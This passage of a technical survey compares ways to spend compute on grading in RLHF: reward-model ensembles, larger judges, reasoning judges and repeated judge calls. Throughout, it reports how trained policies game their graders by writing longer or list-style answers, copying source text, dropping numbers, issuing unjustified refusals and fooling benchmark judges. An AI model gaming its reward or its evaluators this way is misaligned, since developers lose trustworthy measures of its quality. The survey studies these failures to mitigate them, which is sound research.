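| Reward | KL weight 0.3 | KL weight 0.05 | KL weight 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 0.64 | 1.03 | −0.35 |
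| Five fine-tuning seeds, mean | 0.67 | 1.50 | 0.04 |
| Five pretraining seeds, mean | 0.68 | 1.75 | 1.22 |

At the lowest weight, the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble produced worse policies than those that had barely changed. The pretraining ensemble scored about 0.5 points below its best result, so it could be exploited too. With 3-billion-parameter reward models, the three scores at that weight were 2.32, 2.48 and 2.55.

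These scores may overstate the ensembles' quality, because the larger T5 was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble members. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also used PaLM 2, a separate Google model, to compare the outputs. Its comparisons also favored ensembles over single models, but they showed more exploitation in the reinforcement learning runs than the T5 scores did.

#### Exploits that every member rewarded

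Eisenstein and colleagues identified five exploits that even the pretraining ensembles failed to stop:

- On the assistant task, the share of answers written as lists rose to about 50%. In the preference data it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Reddit summaries doubled in length.
- The longest passage that a Reddit summary had in common with the original post also doubled.
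- News summaries became shorter, which leaves less room for factual errors.
- News summaries also left out numbers, for the same benefit.

In the Reddit data, annotators slightly favoured longer summaries and summaries that copied more of the source text. Every member learned this preference and extended it to summaries far longer than any it had seen, so the members' scores rose together and their variance did not reveal the problem. Ensemble members tend to disagree about cases near the boundary between good and bad training examples, but they can agree on a wrong score for outputs far from any training example. Reinforcement learning can push the policy towards those outputs.

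The results for factual news summaries fit this explanation. Writing less was a simple way to raise every member's score, and ensembles of either kind improved only slightly on single models.

### What a full ensemble costs

To use an ensemble of five separate reward models, a developer fine-tunes five models, keeps five sets of weights in memory and runs five forward passes per rollout. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) measured an ensemble of four reward models with 1.1 billion parameters each. Training took about four hours, compared with one hour for a single model, and scoring a batch of 32 texts took 1,544 milliseconds instead of 382, or 4.04 times as long.

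Memory can be a tighter limit than compute. At two bytes per parameter, five 7-billion-parameter reward models take up 70 gigabytes, on top of the memory needed for the policy and PPO's other models. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) left an ensemble of three separate 7-billion-parameter reward models out of the main PPO comparison in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* because they could not load all three.

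Using different pretraining seeds doesn't change the compute needed for scoring, but it greatly increases the compute needed for training. By the operation counts for reading and training, pretraining a 7-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens takes about 1,200 times as much compute as scoring 5 million rollouts of 1,000 tokens with the finished reward model. Few developers would use that much compute for one ensemble member, although they could reuse the pretrained models for other tasks. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained models for this purpose.

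A developer could also spend the same scoring compute on one larger reward model. Five 770-million-parameter members have 3.85 billion parameters in total, slightly more than one of the 3-billion-parameter models, so Eisenstein and colleagues' results allow a rough comparison:

| Test | Five 770M, fine-tuning seeds | Five 770M, pretraining seeds | One 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, best of 64 (win rate) | 81.4% | 85.0% | 85.3% |
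| Assistant, best of 32 (win rate) | 77.6% | 79.2% | 77.9% |
| Reddit summaries, RL, KL weight 0.01 (reference score) | 1.56 | 2.04 | 1.73 |
| Assistant, RL, KL weight 0.025 (reference score) | 2.20 | 2.29 | 2.32 |

The fine-tuning ensemble scored below the single larger model in all four tests. The pretraining ensemble scored clearly above the larger model in one test and close to it in the others. Policies trained with the same KL weight may have moved different distances from the initial policy, so small gaps in the last two rows are weak evidence of a real difference. Still, an ensemble whose members differ only in fine-tuning seed looks like a poor use of scoring compute when a larger pretrained model is available.

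### Cheaper ensembles

Several methods try to keep the benefit of an ensemble while using fewer resources. The table lists the resources each method needs for five members, or for a merged model that replaces them, where M is the number of parameters in one reward model.

| Version | Training | Parameters in memory | Forward passes per rollout |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1 fine-tuning | M | 1 |
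| Five fine-tuning seeds | 5 fine-tunings | 5M | 5 |
| Five pretraining seeds | 5 pretrainings, 5 fine-tunings | 5M | 5 |
| Five heads on one model | 1 fine-tuning | Just over M | 1 |
| Five LoRA adapters | 5 adapters, often after 1 fine-tuning | M plus a few per cent | 5 |
| Averaged weights (WARM) | 5 fine-tunings | M | 1 |
| Merged experts (UMM-RM) | About 2 fine-tunings' time | M | 1 |

#### Several heads on a shared model

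In a reward model, a large network turns text into a list of numbers, and a small final layer, called the head, turns those numbers into a score. A head has only a few thousand parameters, so adding more heads takes almost no extra compute.

In *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation*, Ahmed, Rafailov and colleagues (2024) put three heads on one 1.3-billion-parameter network and used the lowest of their scores as the reward. In PPO, the reference score peaked and then fell when a single model supplied the reward. With three heads, it reached about the same level as with three separate models. The shared network needed one pass through the preference data, while the separate models needed three each before their ensemble prevented exploitation.

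This design allows little diversity, because all the heads receive the same numbers from the network. If the network represents a confident tone and a correct answer in the same way, no head can separate them. Ahmed and colleagues' experiment used one dataset of mostly simple instructions, so it offers few chances to see this weakness.

#### LoRA ensembles

Each member of a LoRA ensemble has its own head and its own adapter, a set of small matrices that LoRA adds to the shared network to change how it processes text. Sharing the network saves memory, but not much arithmetic during scoring. Each adapter alters the results passed from layer to layer, so the system has to run the network again for every member.

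Zhang and colleagues compared three-member ensembles built on a 7-billion-parameter model. They first fine-tuned the whole network, because LoRA adapters alone performed poorly. In best-of-n selection, the LoRA ensemble and the ensemble of separate models did equally well. In PPO, the LoRA ensemble scored 4.35 out of 10 on a conversation benchmark and the shared network with several heads scored 4.20, with standard errors of about 0.1. The difference could be chance, though one would expect a difference in this direction if adapters preserve more diversity.

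Zhai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncertainty-Penalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Diverse Reward LoRA Ensembles*, found that the adapters in an ordinary LoRA ensemble were too similar. Disagreement between the adapters rose early in training and then stopped distinguishing good outputs from exploitative ones. Zhai and colleagues added a term to the training loss that favors differences between adapters. To compute it, they stack the adapters' matrices and measure how many independent directions the result contains, since an identical adapter would add no new directions.

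With five members on a 7-billion-parameter model, the diversity term raised accuracy on held-out preferences from 71.0% to 72.0%, compared with 68.5% for one fully fine-tuned model. The trained parameters amounted to 1.25% of the network. On a model with about 350 million parameters, the term did not change accuracy, but it made disagreement between members rise more steadily as the policy moved away from its starting point. The policy could still exploit the mean score of these more varied members. The reference score stopped falling only when Zhai and colleagues also subtracted a penalty for disagreement.

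#### Averaging the weights

Alexandre Ramé and colleagues proposed WARM, short for weight averaged reward models, in 2024. A developer fine-tunes several reward models and averages their weights, parameter by parameter, into a single model:

$$\theta_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\theta_i$$

A reward model made by averaging the weights of several others uses as much memory and compute as one reward model. Averaging works here because, as *Rewarded soups* (2023) explains, models fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights stay linearly connected, meaning that models with weights between theirs also perform well. Averaging the weights of two unrelated networks would normally produce a useless one.

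That requirement rules out members with different pretraining seeds, which Eisenstein and colleagues found most useful. *Barycentric Anchored Weight Search for Robust Model Merging* (2026) describes the same trade-off for model merging in general, where averaging adds no inference compute but full ensembles cover more diverse solutions. An averaged model also returns only one score, so a developer cannot take the minimum across members or penalise disagreement between them.

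#### Merging experts

Fu and Xue released UMM-RM, an "upcycle-and-merge" reward model, in December 2025 and revised the paper in October 2026. They copy parts of each layer of a fine-tuned model into eight "experts". One expert processes every token with a fixed weight of 0.75. A router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token, and these share the remaining 0.25. After training the model on preference data, they average the eight experts into one, again giving the expert that processes every token a weight of 0.75. They set the other weights using 1,000 preference pairs.

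The merged model took about two hours to train, half as long as an ensemble of four, and scored text as fast as an ordinary reward model. Before merging, the eight-expert model took 2.39 times as long to score text. On one set of human preferences about helpfulness, the merged model with six active experts agreed with the annotators 57.6% of the time, compared with 55.0% for the mean of four separate models. In PPO, the merged model generally reached higher reference scores than the ensembles and a three-model version of WARM.

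The evidence is limited. The single reward model in that accuracy comparison scored 44.6%, worse than guessing, so the ensembles had a very weak starting point. The reference judge was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. The merged model resisted exploitation better than a single one, but its reference score still peaked and then fell. The experts all start as copies of the same layers, so this method also lacks the diversity that comes from separate pretraining.

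### What later work has confirmed and corrected

Later experiments gave less support to conservative formulas than Coste and colleagues' experiment did. Eisenstein and colleagues found that the mean usually did as well as any other rule. The minimum and the penalised mean did slightly better only for smaller models on the Reddit task. Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between the mean and a penalised mean when the ensemble's members had 7 billion parameters.

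Fu and Xue's results point the same way. They reran the three original formulas with four 1.1-billion-parameter members, and an AI judge compared the resulting policies with the policy trained on their merged six-expert model:

| Ensemble formula | Ensemble policy wins | Tie | Merged-model policy wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.6% | 60.4% | 22.0% |
| Penalised mean | 13.7% | 62.4% | 23.9% |
| Minimum | 11.5% | 60.2% | 28.3% |

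The mean came closest to the merged model, and it also did best against the four-expert version.

Small ensemble members and noisy labels may explain much of the earlier advantage of conservative formulas, since both make individual members less reliable. Small size alone does not explain it, because the advantage also appeared with 1.3-billion-parameter members when a quarter of the labels were flipped. In that setting, Coste and colleagues' policies won 63% of comparisons against single-model policies under the penalised mean and 56% under the mean.

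Newer evidence supports Eisenstein and colleagues' warning about shared mistakes. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open reward models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on 967 pairs of answers, each containing a good answer and one that used a known exploit, such as removing necessary caveats. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs overall. Size did not reliably predict performance, as the 20-billion-parameter model averaged 80%, below a 3-billion-parameter model at 83%.

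Some weaknesses were specific to particular models. In one category of answers that imitated legal authority, six models chose correctly at least 83% of the time, while the other two did so only 34% and 44% of the time. An ensemble of all eight could probably correct the errors of those two. In one category of faulty legal reasoning, however, the eight models ranged from 46% to 79%, so none was reliable. How much an ensemble would help depends on whether the models failed on the same pairs, which these averages do not show.

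The same experiments suggest that a developer can fix some known exploits without extra scoring compute. For each reward model, the researchers estimated the directions in its internal representation that separated exploitative answers from good ones, then removed those directions from the head. This raised accuracy on the targeted categories by an average of 21.1 percentage points. They did not train a policy against the edited models, so the experiments do not show how long the improvement would last once a policy learned to exploit other flaws.

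## Larger judges and judges that reason longer

An ensemble divides grading compute among several models. A developer can also put that compute into a single judge by choosing a model with more parameters or by letting the judge generate more reasoning before it answers. Extra parameters increase the compute needed for every token the judge reads or generates, while longer reasoning only adds generated tokens.

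### More parameters

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured the effect of judge size, using judges that answer in one word. Wang trained a policy with 0.5 billion parameters on school mathematics problems. The judge received each problem and solution but not the correct answer, and the reward depended on how strongly it favored "Yes" over "No" when asked whether the final answer was right. The table covers three judges from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The formula gives the grading shares, assuming the judge reads each rollout once.

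| Judge size | Grading share | Wrong answers accepted before training | Wrong answers accepted in steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 44% | 45% | 99% |
| 3B | 61% | 27% | 86% |
| 7B | 79% | 16% | 47% |

Under the two smaller judges, the false-positive rate rose halfway from its starting value to 100% within about 20 steps for one and 26 for the other. Under the 7B judge, only one run in four got that far. The wrongly accepted answers were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake. For example, the 7B judge accepted a solution from a second policy with 1.5 billion parameters that was correct until the last line, where the policy added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

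The policy's accuracy on new problems stayed at 33% with the 7B judge and fell to 9% with the smallest judge. Wang also trained the 1.5B policy with true grades, which raised its accuracy by about 5 percentage points, but no judge gave that policy a detectable improvement.

Size also matters less than the choice of model. A 7B judge from another family, OLMo 2, uses over twice as much compute as the 3B Qwen judge but ended up accepting 89% of wrong answers, slightly more than the Qwen judge did. An 8B Llama judge accepted 76%.

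Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern on general instructions. They trained three policies of 4B to 8B parameters against non-reasoning judges of 1.7B, 4B, 8B and 14B parameters, and the policies exploited every judge. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their score from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b, dropped. With larger judges, the reference score peaked higher and dropped later. Adding a KL penalty to the run with the 14B judge did not prevent exploitation at any of the four weights they tried.

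A larger judge can still be worth the extra compute if the developer stops training in time. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) trained policies to write stories. For each prompt, the policy wrote two stories, the judge compared them in both orders, and the update made the chosen story more likely. With a 4B policy and judges that answered without reasoning, replacing a 4B judge with a 14B one raised the policy's best ratings by 163 Elo points, which corresponds to winning 72% of comparisons on the usual Elo scale. By the formula, it also raised grading's share of compute from 33% to 64%. Ratings kept improving with judges larger than the policy, so equal size is not a natural point to stop enlarging the judge.

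### How developers train a reasoning judge

A judge that answers immediately has to recognize a fault in a single pass, while one that reasons first can redo a calculation, count the words or compare a claim with the prompt, if it has learned to.

Liu and colleagues taught their judges in two stages. In the first, gpt-oss-120b wrote out its reasoning and a score from 0 to 9 for each of about 164,000 answers, and the smaller judge learned to reproduce both. This imitation of a stronger model's output is called distillation. The second stage was reinforcement learning, with the judge in the role of the policy. It wrote its own reasoning and a score ŝ, and earned a reward for coming close to the reference judge's score s:

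$$r = 1 - \frac{(\hat{s}-s)^2}{81}$$

A score two points off earns 0.95, a score nine points off earns 0, and a reply without a valid score earns −1. Most of the improvement in this stage came from better formatting. After imitation alone, 5% to 10% of the judge's replies were malformed, for example because they repeated endlessly, and reinforcement learning reduced that share to under 1%.

This training uses compute only once. The durations and GPU counts that Liu and colleagues report imply about 160 to 240 GPU-hours for two or three passes of imitation and about 640 to 1,280 for the reinforcement learning. Training a non-reasoning judge, which learned only the scores, took 80 to 160 GPU-hours. Serving a reasoning judge during one policy run took about 3,800.

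NVIDIA skipped the imitation stage for a judge it used in production, training it with reinforcement learning alone. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that the company started with a Qwen model that could already reason and that uses 22 billion of its 235 billion parameters per token. The judge compared two answers, scored each for helpfulness and ranked them. Its reward fell as its scores and ranking moved further from those in the preference data. NVIDIA then used the judge to train a much smaller policy. The judge's accuracy rose steadily on two public benchmarks and an internal test, but the other experiments in this section show that such accuracy is weak evidence of how well a judge will grade when a policy is trained against it.

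### What longer reasoning achieved

Liu and colleagues varied how long the judge reasoned by setting gpt-oss-120b to low, medium or high effort when it wrote the examples for the judge to imitate. The next table compares the resulting 8B judges with several alternatives. The agreement scores are Krippendorff's alpha multiplied by 100, so 100 means perfect agreement with the reference judge and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

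| Judge | Average reasoning tokens | Agreement | Policies' scores from the reference judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 79.9 | Severe exploitation |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 86.0 | Better than low effort, worse than high |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 89.3 | Rose until the end of training |
| 8B, reinforcement learning only | Not given | 86.0 | Exploitation |
| 14B, no reasoning | None | 87.8 | Exploitation |
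| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | None | 89.7 | Exploitation |

Policies trained with judges that reasoned longer received higher scores from the reference judge, and only those trained with high-effort judges kept improving throughout training. This included policies trained with a 4B high-effort judge, although that judge agreed with the reference judge slightly less often than the 14B non-reasoning judge did. The low-effort judge had about a quarter fewer training examples than the others, which may explain a little of its weakness.

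The fourth row shows that reasoning alone was not enough to prevent exploitation. Judges trained with reinforcement learning without first imitating gpt-oss-120b also wrote out their reasoning, but policies exploited them in much the same way as they exploited non-reasoning judges. When the judge was an ordinary Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason but given no extra training, its scores rose quickly, but the policy improved very little by the reference judge's standard.

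The last row tests whether a rubric can replace reasoning. For each prompt, gpt-oss-120b wrote a list of criteria, which the 14B judge used both during its own training and when grading the policy. The rubrics raised its agreement above that of every reasoning judge in the table, but the policies still exploited the judge.

Reasoning judges also had to be above a minimum size to resist exploitation. Policies exploited a 1.7B reasoning judge, though less severely than a non-reasoning judge of the same size and after reaching a higher peak.

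### How the policies earned their high scores

The reference scores of policies trained on the 4B and 8B reasoning judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then sharply. Liu and colleagues read the outputs and found that the policies had learned the unjustified refusals described earlier and had improved little at their tasks.

This pattern fooled the reference judge even though it was instructed to give very poor marks to answers crafted to win a high score. Rewriting the instructions several times to target the pattern did not help.

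A public benchmark did not reveal the problem either. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 compares a model's answers with those of a fixed opponent. An 8B Llama policy trained with the 4B reasoning judge scored 89.6%, ahead of DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2% and Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%, both far larger. A second Llama policy, trained with a judge that compared pairs of answers, scored 86.2% on the benchmark's difficult prompts, just below o3 at 86.8%. Policies that started from two Qwen models scored lower on the benchmark.

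Long reasoning removed some judging errors. A policy trained on a non-reasoning judge soon learned to produce outputs that the reference judge would have rejected, and high-effort judges largely prevented this. With further training, however, the policy learned to produce outputs that both its own judge and the reference judge overrated. A rising reference score in the table therefore shows only that the policy was not exploiting mistakes peculiar to its own judge.

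Imitation may even have helped create the problem. A judge that has learned to reason like gpt-oss-120b will probably make the same mistakes. That would explain why judges trained without imitation looked worse, because they made more errors that the reference judge didn't share and could therefore detect. Part of the distilled judges' apparent advantage would then come from sharing the reference judge's errors, and the experiment can't separate this part from a real gain in robustness because gpt-oss-120b provided both the training examples and the final scores.

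GPT-4.1 wasn't used in training, so its errors can't come from this imitation. But OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, and the benchmark results don't show whether judges from other companies would have made the same mistake. A developer who uses a distilled judge would need at least one reference judge from another company, and would also need people to read some of the outputs.

### When reasoning judges did worse

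Raychev and colleagues found the opposite in their story-writing experiments. They compared judges that answered immediately with judges that reasoned first, at five sizes from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed test set at every size. In training, however, the judges that answered immediately produced the higher-rated policy in seven of eight matched comparisons. Across all eight, the policies trained on these judges peaked an average of 126 Elo points higher, equivalent to a win rate of roughly 67%. Policies trained on reasoning judges also lost more after their peak, an average of 130 points compared with 60.

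Unlike the high-effort judges of Liu and colleagues, these reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning alone. Raychev and colleagues had tried training a 4B judge to imitate reasoning written by a 32B Qwen model, but this raised its accuracy only from 60.0% to 64.7%, while reinforcement learning raised it to 83.2%. Their result therefore agrees with the earlier finding that policies readily exploit reasoning judges trained by reinforcement learning alone.

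Raychev and colleagues acknowledge that their reference judge may have favored the judges that came out ahead, because it shared their format and training method. It was a 32B Qwen model that answered without reasoning and had learned from votes on Reddit stories. When a larger Qwen model compared 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the immediate judges' policies in 42, close to an even split. High ratings also did not mean varied writing. In one setting, the best-rated policy began 94% of its stories with the same line.

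In both studies, the judges most similar to the reference judge appeared to train the best policies. Reasoning judges that had imitated the reference did better in the study with a reasoning reference, and immediate judges did better in the study with an immediate one. One would expect this if the scores partly measured how closely the training judge resembled the reference, but two experiments in different domains are too few to establish that.

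#### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

Reinforcement learning on verdicts might leave a reasoning judge weak because a correct verdict receives the full reward whatever reasoning came before it. In *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked how often models gave the same reasons as human experts when comparing two answers. Even the best models matched only about 40% of the experts' reasons. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini chose the better answer about equally often, but o3-mini matched almost 50% fewer of the reasons.

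One of their examples compares two sets of advertisements limited to 100 characters. Both models preferred the correct set. The o3 model checked the lengths and found that the other set broke the limit, while o3-mini accepted a heading in the correct set that said its advertisements were under 100 characters. A judge that relies on such headings would reward any policy that learned to write them.

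Wang, Liu and colleagues trained judges with a reward that multiplies a score for the verdict by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the experts', so a correct verdict with poor reasons earns little. The share of matching reasons rose from 25% to 37%, whereas training on verdicts alone had lowered it. Policies trained with the new judge improved by 7% on creative writing in Arena-Hard. This gain is weak evidence of better writing, and less informative than the change in the judge's reasons, because an 8B policy had already scored nearly 90% on that benchmark by deceiving the judge.

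Additional training can also make a judge easier to exploit. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a 1.5B model fine-tuned to check mathematical answers. It was very accurate on fixed test data, but a policy trained against it learned to exploit it, and training eventually collapsed. The same experiment with the original model showed no such instability.

### What longer reasoning costs

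The grading-share formula gives the compute added by each increase in reasoning length. The next table assumes an 8B policy that writes 1,000-token answers and a judge that reads each answer once, with little other text. It also assumes that the 4B judge's reasoning is as long as the 8B judge's.

| Judge | Tokens written | Grading share | Total compute compared with free grading |
|---|---|---|---|
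| 8B, no reasoning | About 1 | 20% | 1.25× |
| 8B, low effort | 43 | 21% | 1.26× |
| 8B, medium effort | 200 | 23% | 1.30× |
| 8B, high effort | 982 | 33% | 1.50× |
| 8B, at the length limit | 4,096 | 56% | 2.27× |
| 4B, high effort | 982 | 20% | 1.25× |
| 14B, no reasoning | About 1 | 30% | 1.44× |

Lengthening the judge's output from 43 to 200 tokens added 3% to the compute of the whole run and raised agreement by 6.1 points. Lengthening it from 200 to 982 tokens added another 15% and raised agreement by 3.4 points. The second increase improved agreement less for the compute it used, but it was the one that kept the policies' reference scores rising.

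Reasoning was also a better use of compute than a larger model in these experiments, at least by the reference judge's scores. The 4B reasoning judge does a little over half as much arithmetic per grade as the 14B judge that answers without reasoning.

The comparison is less favorable in time, because models write much more slowly than they read. A high-effort 8B judge does about twice the arithmetic of a non-reasoning one. If writing a token takes five times as long as reading one, which is about the ratio between rollouts and grading in the 14B run described earlier, the high-effort judge takes nearly six times as long per grade. Liu, Xu and colleagues found a similar slowdown in their survey. In fairly controlled comparisons, reward models that generate text were about five times slower than those that output only a number.

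For long rollouts, longer reasoning adds even less compute relative to a larger judge. Suppose an agent writes 100,000 tokens and an equally large judge reads all of them and writes 1,000. Doubling the judge's reasoning to 2,000 tokens leaves the grading share at about 20%. Doubling the judge's parameters raises it to 34%, because the larger model has to process the whole rollout. However, a judge may need far more than 2,000 tokens to check so much work.

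### A weak and a strong judge with the same rubrics

Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, with a strong one, gpt-oss-120b, in otherwise identical training runs on medical and science questions. The two models differ in size and training as well as in reasoning, so the comparison shows the value of a better judge without showing which kind of spending made it better. Each judge checked a rollout against every criterion in its rubric. Before training, the researchers compared the judges' verdicts with the majority view of three frontier models:

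| | Weak judge, medical | Strong judge, medical | Weak judge, science | Strong judge, science |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positives | 10.3% | 4.8% | 19.8% | 5.5% |
| False negatives | 6.8% | 3.2% | 4.4% | 2.4% |

These percentages are shares of all the criteria checked, a different base from the false-positive rate in the mathematics experiments above.

Under the weak judge, the exploitation rate (the share of newly credited criteria that all three frontier models rejected) rose from 39% to 65% on medical criteria. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%. On science questions, the rate rose from 63% to 75% under the weak judge and stayed between 19% and 28% under the strong one.

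Across all the runs, the weak judge wrongly credited policies with meeting about seven times as many criteria as the strong judge did. Before training, the weak judge had produced only about twice as many false positives on medical questions. Training widened the difference, so comparing error rates before training understates the benefit of a better judge.

On the outside medical benchmark, the strong judge's policy kept nearly all of its gain, while the weak judge's policy lost a quarter of its gain. The strong judge's policy rose from 0.214 to 0.319 and ended at 0.316, while the weak judge's policy ended at 0.277. Using a larger policy did not fix the weak judge's problem. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned higher reference scores than the 7B one, but their exploitation rate also started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

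The strong judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but less often. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted all 53,447 wrongly credited criteria from the four main runs. In 36% of cases, the judge gave full credit to a rollout that met only part of a criterion, such as by naming two of three required symptoms. In 35%, it credited something the rollout had only implied or left without the required explanation. In the remaining 29%, the rollout was on the right topic but did not make the specific point. These proportions were nearly the same for both judges and hardly changed during training.

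A developer may get most of the accuracy without the largest judge. On the medical criteria, gpt-oss-20b had 5.0% false positives, almost as few as the much larger gpt-oss-120b. GPT-5 had 4.4%, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 30 billion parameters, had 37.1%. The main runs used only the weak and the strong judge, so they do not show whether gpt-oss-20b would resist exploitation as well.

### Faults that the rubric leaves out

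A better judge applies a rubric more accurately, but it can't penalize a fault that the rubric doesn't mention. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine require particular content and one requires that the answer contain no false statements. A short, accurate answer that covers four of the nine points scores 0.5. A longer answer that covers six points and contains a dangerous error scores 0.6. A judge that never makes a mistake would still give the second answer the higher score, and training would push the policy towards it.

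Mahmoud and colleagues classified 12,956 criteria from the rubrics in their experiments, which covered 500 prompts. They found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded the presence of something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of presentation. Only 3.6% went to checking that statements were correct and 5.0% to avoiding something undesirable. This imbalance is hard to avoid, because a rubric's author can list the facts a good answer should contain but can't foresee every way an answer might mislead or ramble.

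The policy trained on the strong judge met 42.5% of the presence criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its score on the remaining criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Its medical answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters and contained more false claims.

To see whether the answers had improved overall, the researchers asked the same three frontier models to compare the trained policy with its starting model. The judges preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table gives their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

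| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Only completeness improved, which is the quality the rubrics rewarded most directly. The evidence is correlational because the researchers did not retrain the policy with a more balanced rubric. The frontier models could also share a bias toward short answers, although they rated factual correctness separately and it also fell.

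Using more compute for the judge still reduced the harm. On medical questions, overall quality fell by 2.26 points under the weak judge and 0.95 under the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even in the best of these four runs, the trained policy beat its starting model in only 37.6% of the comparisons without a rubric.

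## Asking the same judge several times

A developer can also have the same judge grade each rollout several times and combine the grades into one reward. This can help because a language model picks each token at random, following the probabilities it calculates, so a judge may catch an error in one call and miss it in the next. Repeating a reward model doesn't help, because it gives the same rollout the same score every time.

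A setting called temperature controls how randomly a model chooses tokens. At temperature zero the model should always pick the most likely token, but some variation remains. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts at temperature zero and then repeated the comparison unchanged. The total scores were similar, but individual verdicts changed substantially, and a policy trains on those verdicts.

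### What averaging removes

Suppose a judge scores a rollout from 1 to 10. Its score on call j has three parts:

$$s_j = q + b + \varepsilon_j$$

Here q is the rollout's true quality, b is the judge's consistent bias on this rollout, and ε is the variation on that call, with standard deviation σ. If the calls are independent, the average of k scores has an expected squared error of

$$b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{k}$$

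If a judge has a bias of 1 point and a standard deviation of 2, the mean squared error of its average score is 5 for one call, 2 for four calls and 1.25 for sixteen. More calls can't bring the error below 1, because averaging doesn't remove the bias.

Training depends on how rollouts compare, so it also matters how often the better of two gets the higher average. If the variation follows a bell curve, this probability is

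$$P = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\Delta}{\sigma}\sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and Δ is how far the better rollout would lead if the judge scored both endlessly. When Δ is half of σ, the judge ranks the pair correctly 64% of the time with one call each, 84% with eight and 98% with 32. If bias reverses the gap, the same calls reduce the success rate from 36% to 16% and then 2%. *RUBRIC-ARROW* (2026), a method for training judges, includes a related proof that comparing a score with the average of several scores for the other answer beats comparing single scores. The proof also requires Δ to be positive.

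### What voting changes

For pass-or-fail verdicts, the developer can average the k verdicts or take a majority vote. If the judge accepts an output with probability p on each call, an odd number of votes passes it with probability

$$\sum_{i=(k+1)/2}^{k} \binom{k}{i}\, p^i (1-p)^{k-i}$$

| Accepted per call | Majority of 3 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 2% |
| 30% | 22% | 10% |
| 40% | 35% | 27% |
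| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 73% |
| 80% | 90% | 98% |

If a loophole gets a passing verdict with probability p on each call, taking a majority vote over several calls makes it succeed less often when p is below one half and more often when p is above one half. Averaging the verdicts leaves the expected reward at p.

This difference can decide whether a trick earns more reward than an ordinary attempt. Suppose a policy solves 30% of its problems, and on each call the judge accepts 80% of correct solutions and 10% of wrong ones. The table compares the expected reward of an ordinary attempt with that of two tricks that don't solve the problem.

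| Behavior | One call | Average of 9 | Majority of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attempt | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Trick accepted 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.27 |
| Trick accepted 60% of the time | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |

Voting, unlike averaging, ensures that the weaker trick earns less reward than an ordinary attempt, but it increases the reward for the stronger trick. Requiring seven votes out of nine would cut the stronger trick's acceptance rate to 23%, but it would also lower the rate for correct solutions from 98% to 74%.

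Averaging can also affect GRPO's updates, even though it doesn't change the expected reward. It reduces the spread of rewards within a group, and GRPO divides by that spread. If a trick has a higher expected reward than the other responses, the same gap therefore becomes a larger advantage.

### DeepSeek-GRM

DeepSeek published an early test of repeated grading in April 2025. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek-GRM, a judge with 27 billion parameters. It writes principles for the prompt, critiques the answers by those principles and scores each answer from 1 to 10. The method adds up each answer's scores from all calls. With 32 calls, the total can range from 32 to 320, which separates many answers that would tie on a single call.

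The system shuffles the answers before each call. If a judge favors whichever answer comes first, a fixed order produces a consistent bias, but shuffling turns that bias into variation that averaging removes. Shuffling and averaging don't remove a preference for long or confident answers, because reordering the answers doesn't change those features.

The next table gives overall scores on a set of reward-model benchmarks. In the last column, a second model rated the critiques, and the system counted only the votes from the better-rated half.

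| Calls | All votes counted | Best half counted |
|---|---|---|
| 1, always the likeliest token | 69.9 | |
| 1, random sampling | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

Using 32 votes raised the score from 69.9 to 71.0. Votes are useful only if they differ, so the judge had to sample at random, which lowered the score from a single call by 2 points. Much of the gain from voting only made up for this loss. Going from eight votes to 32 quadrupled the calls and added 0.4 points.

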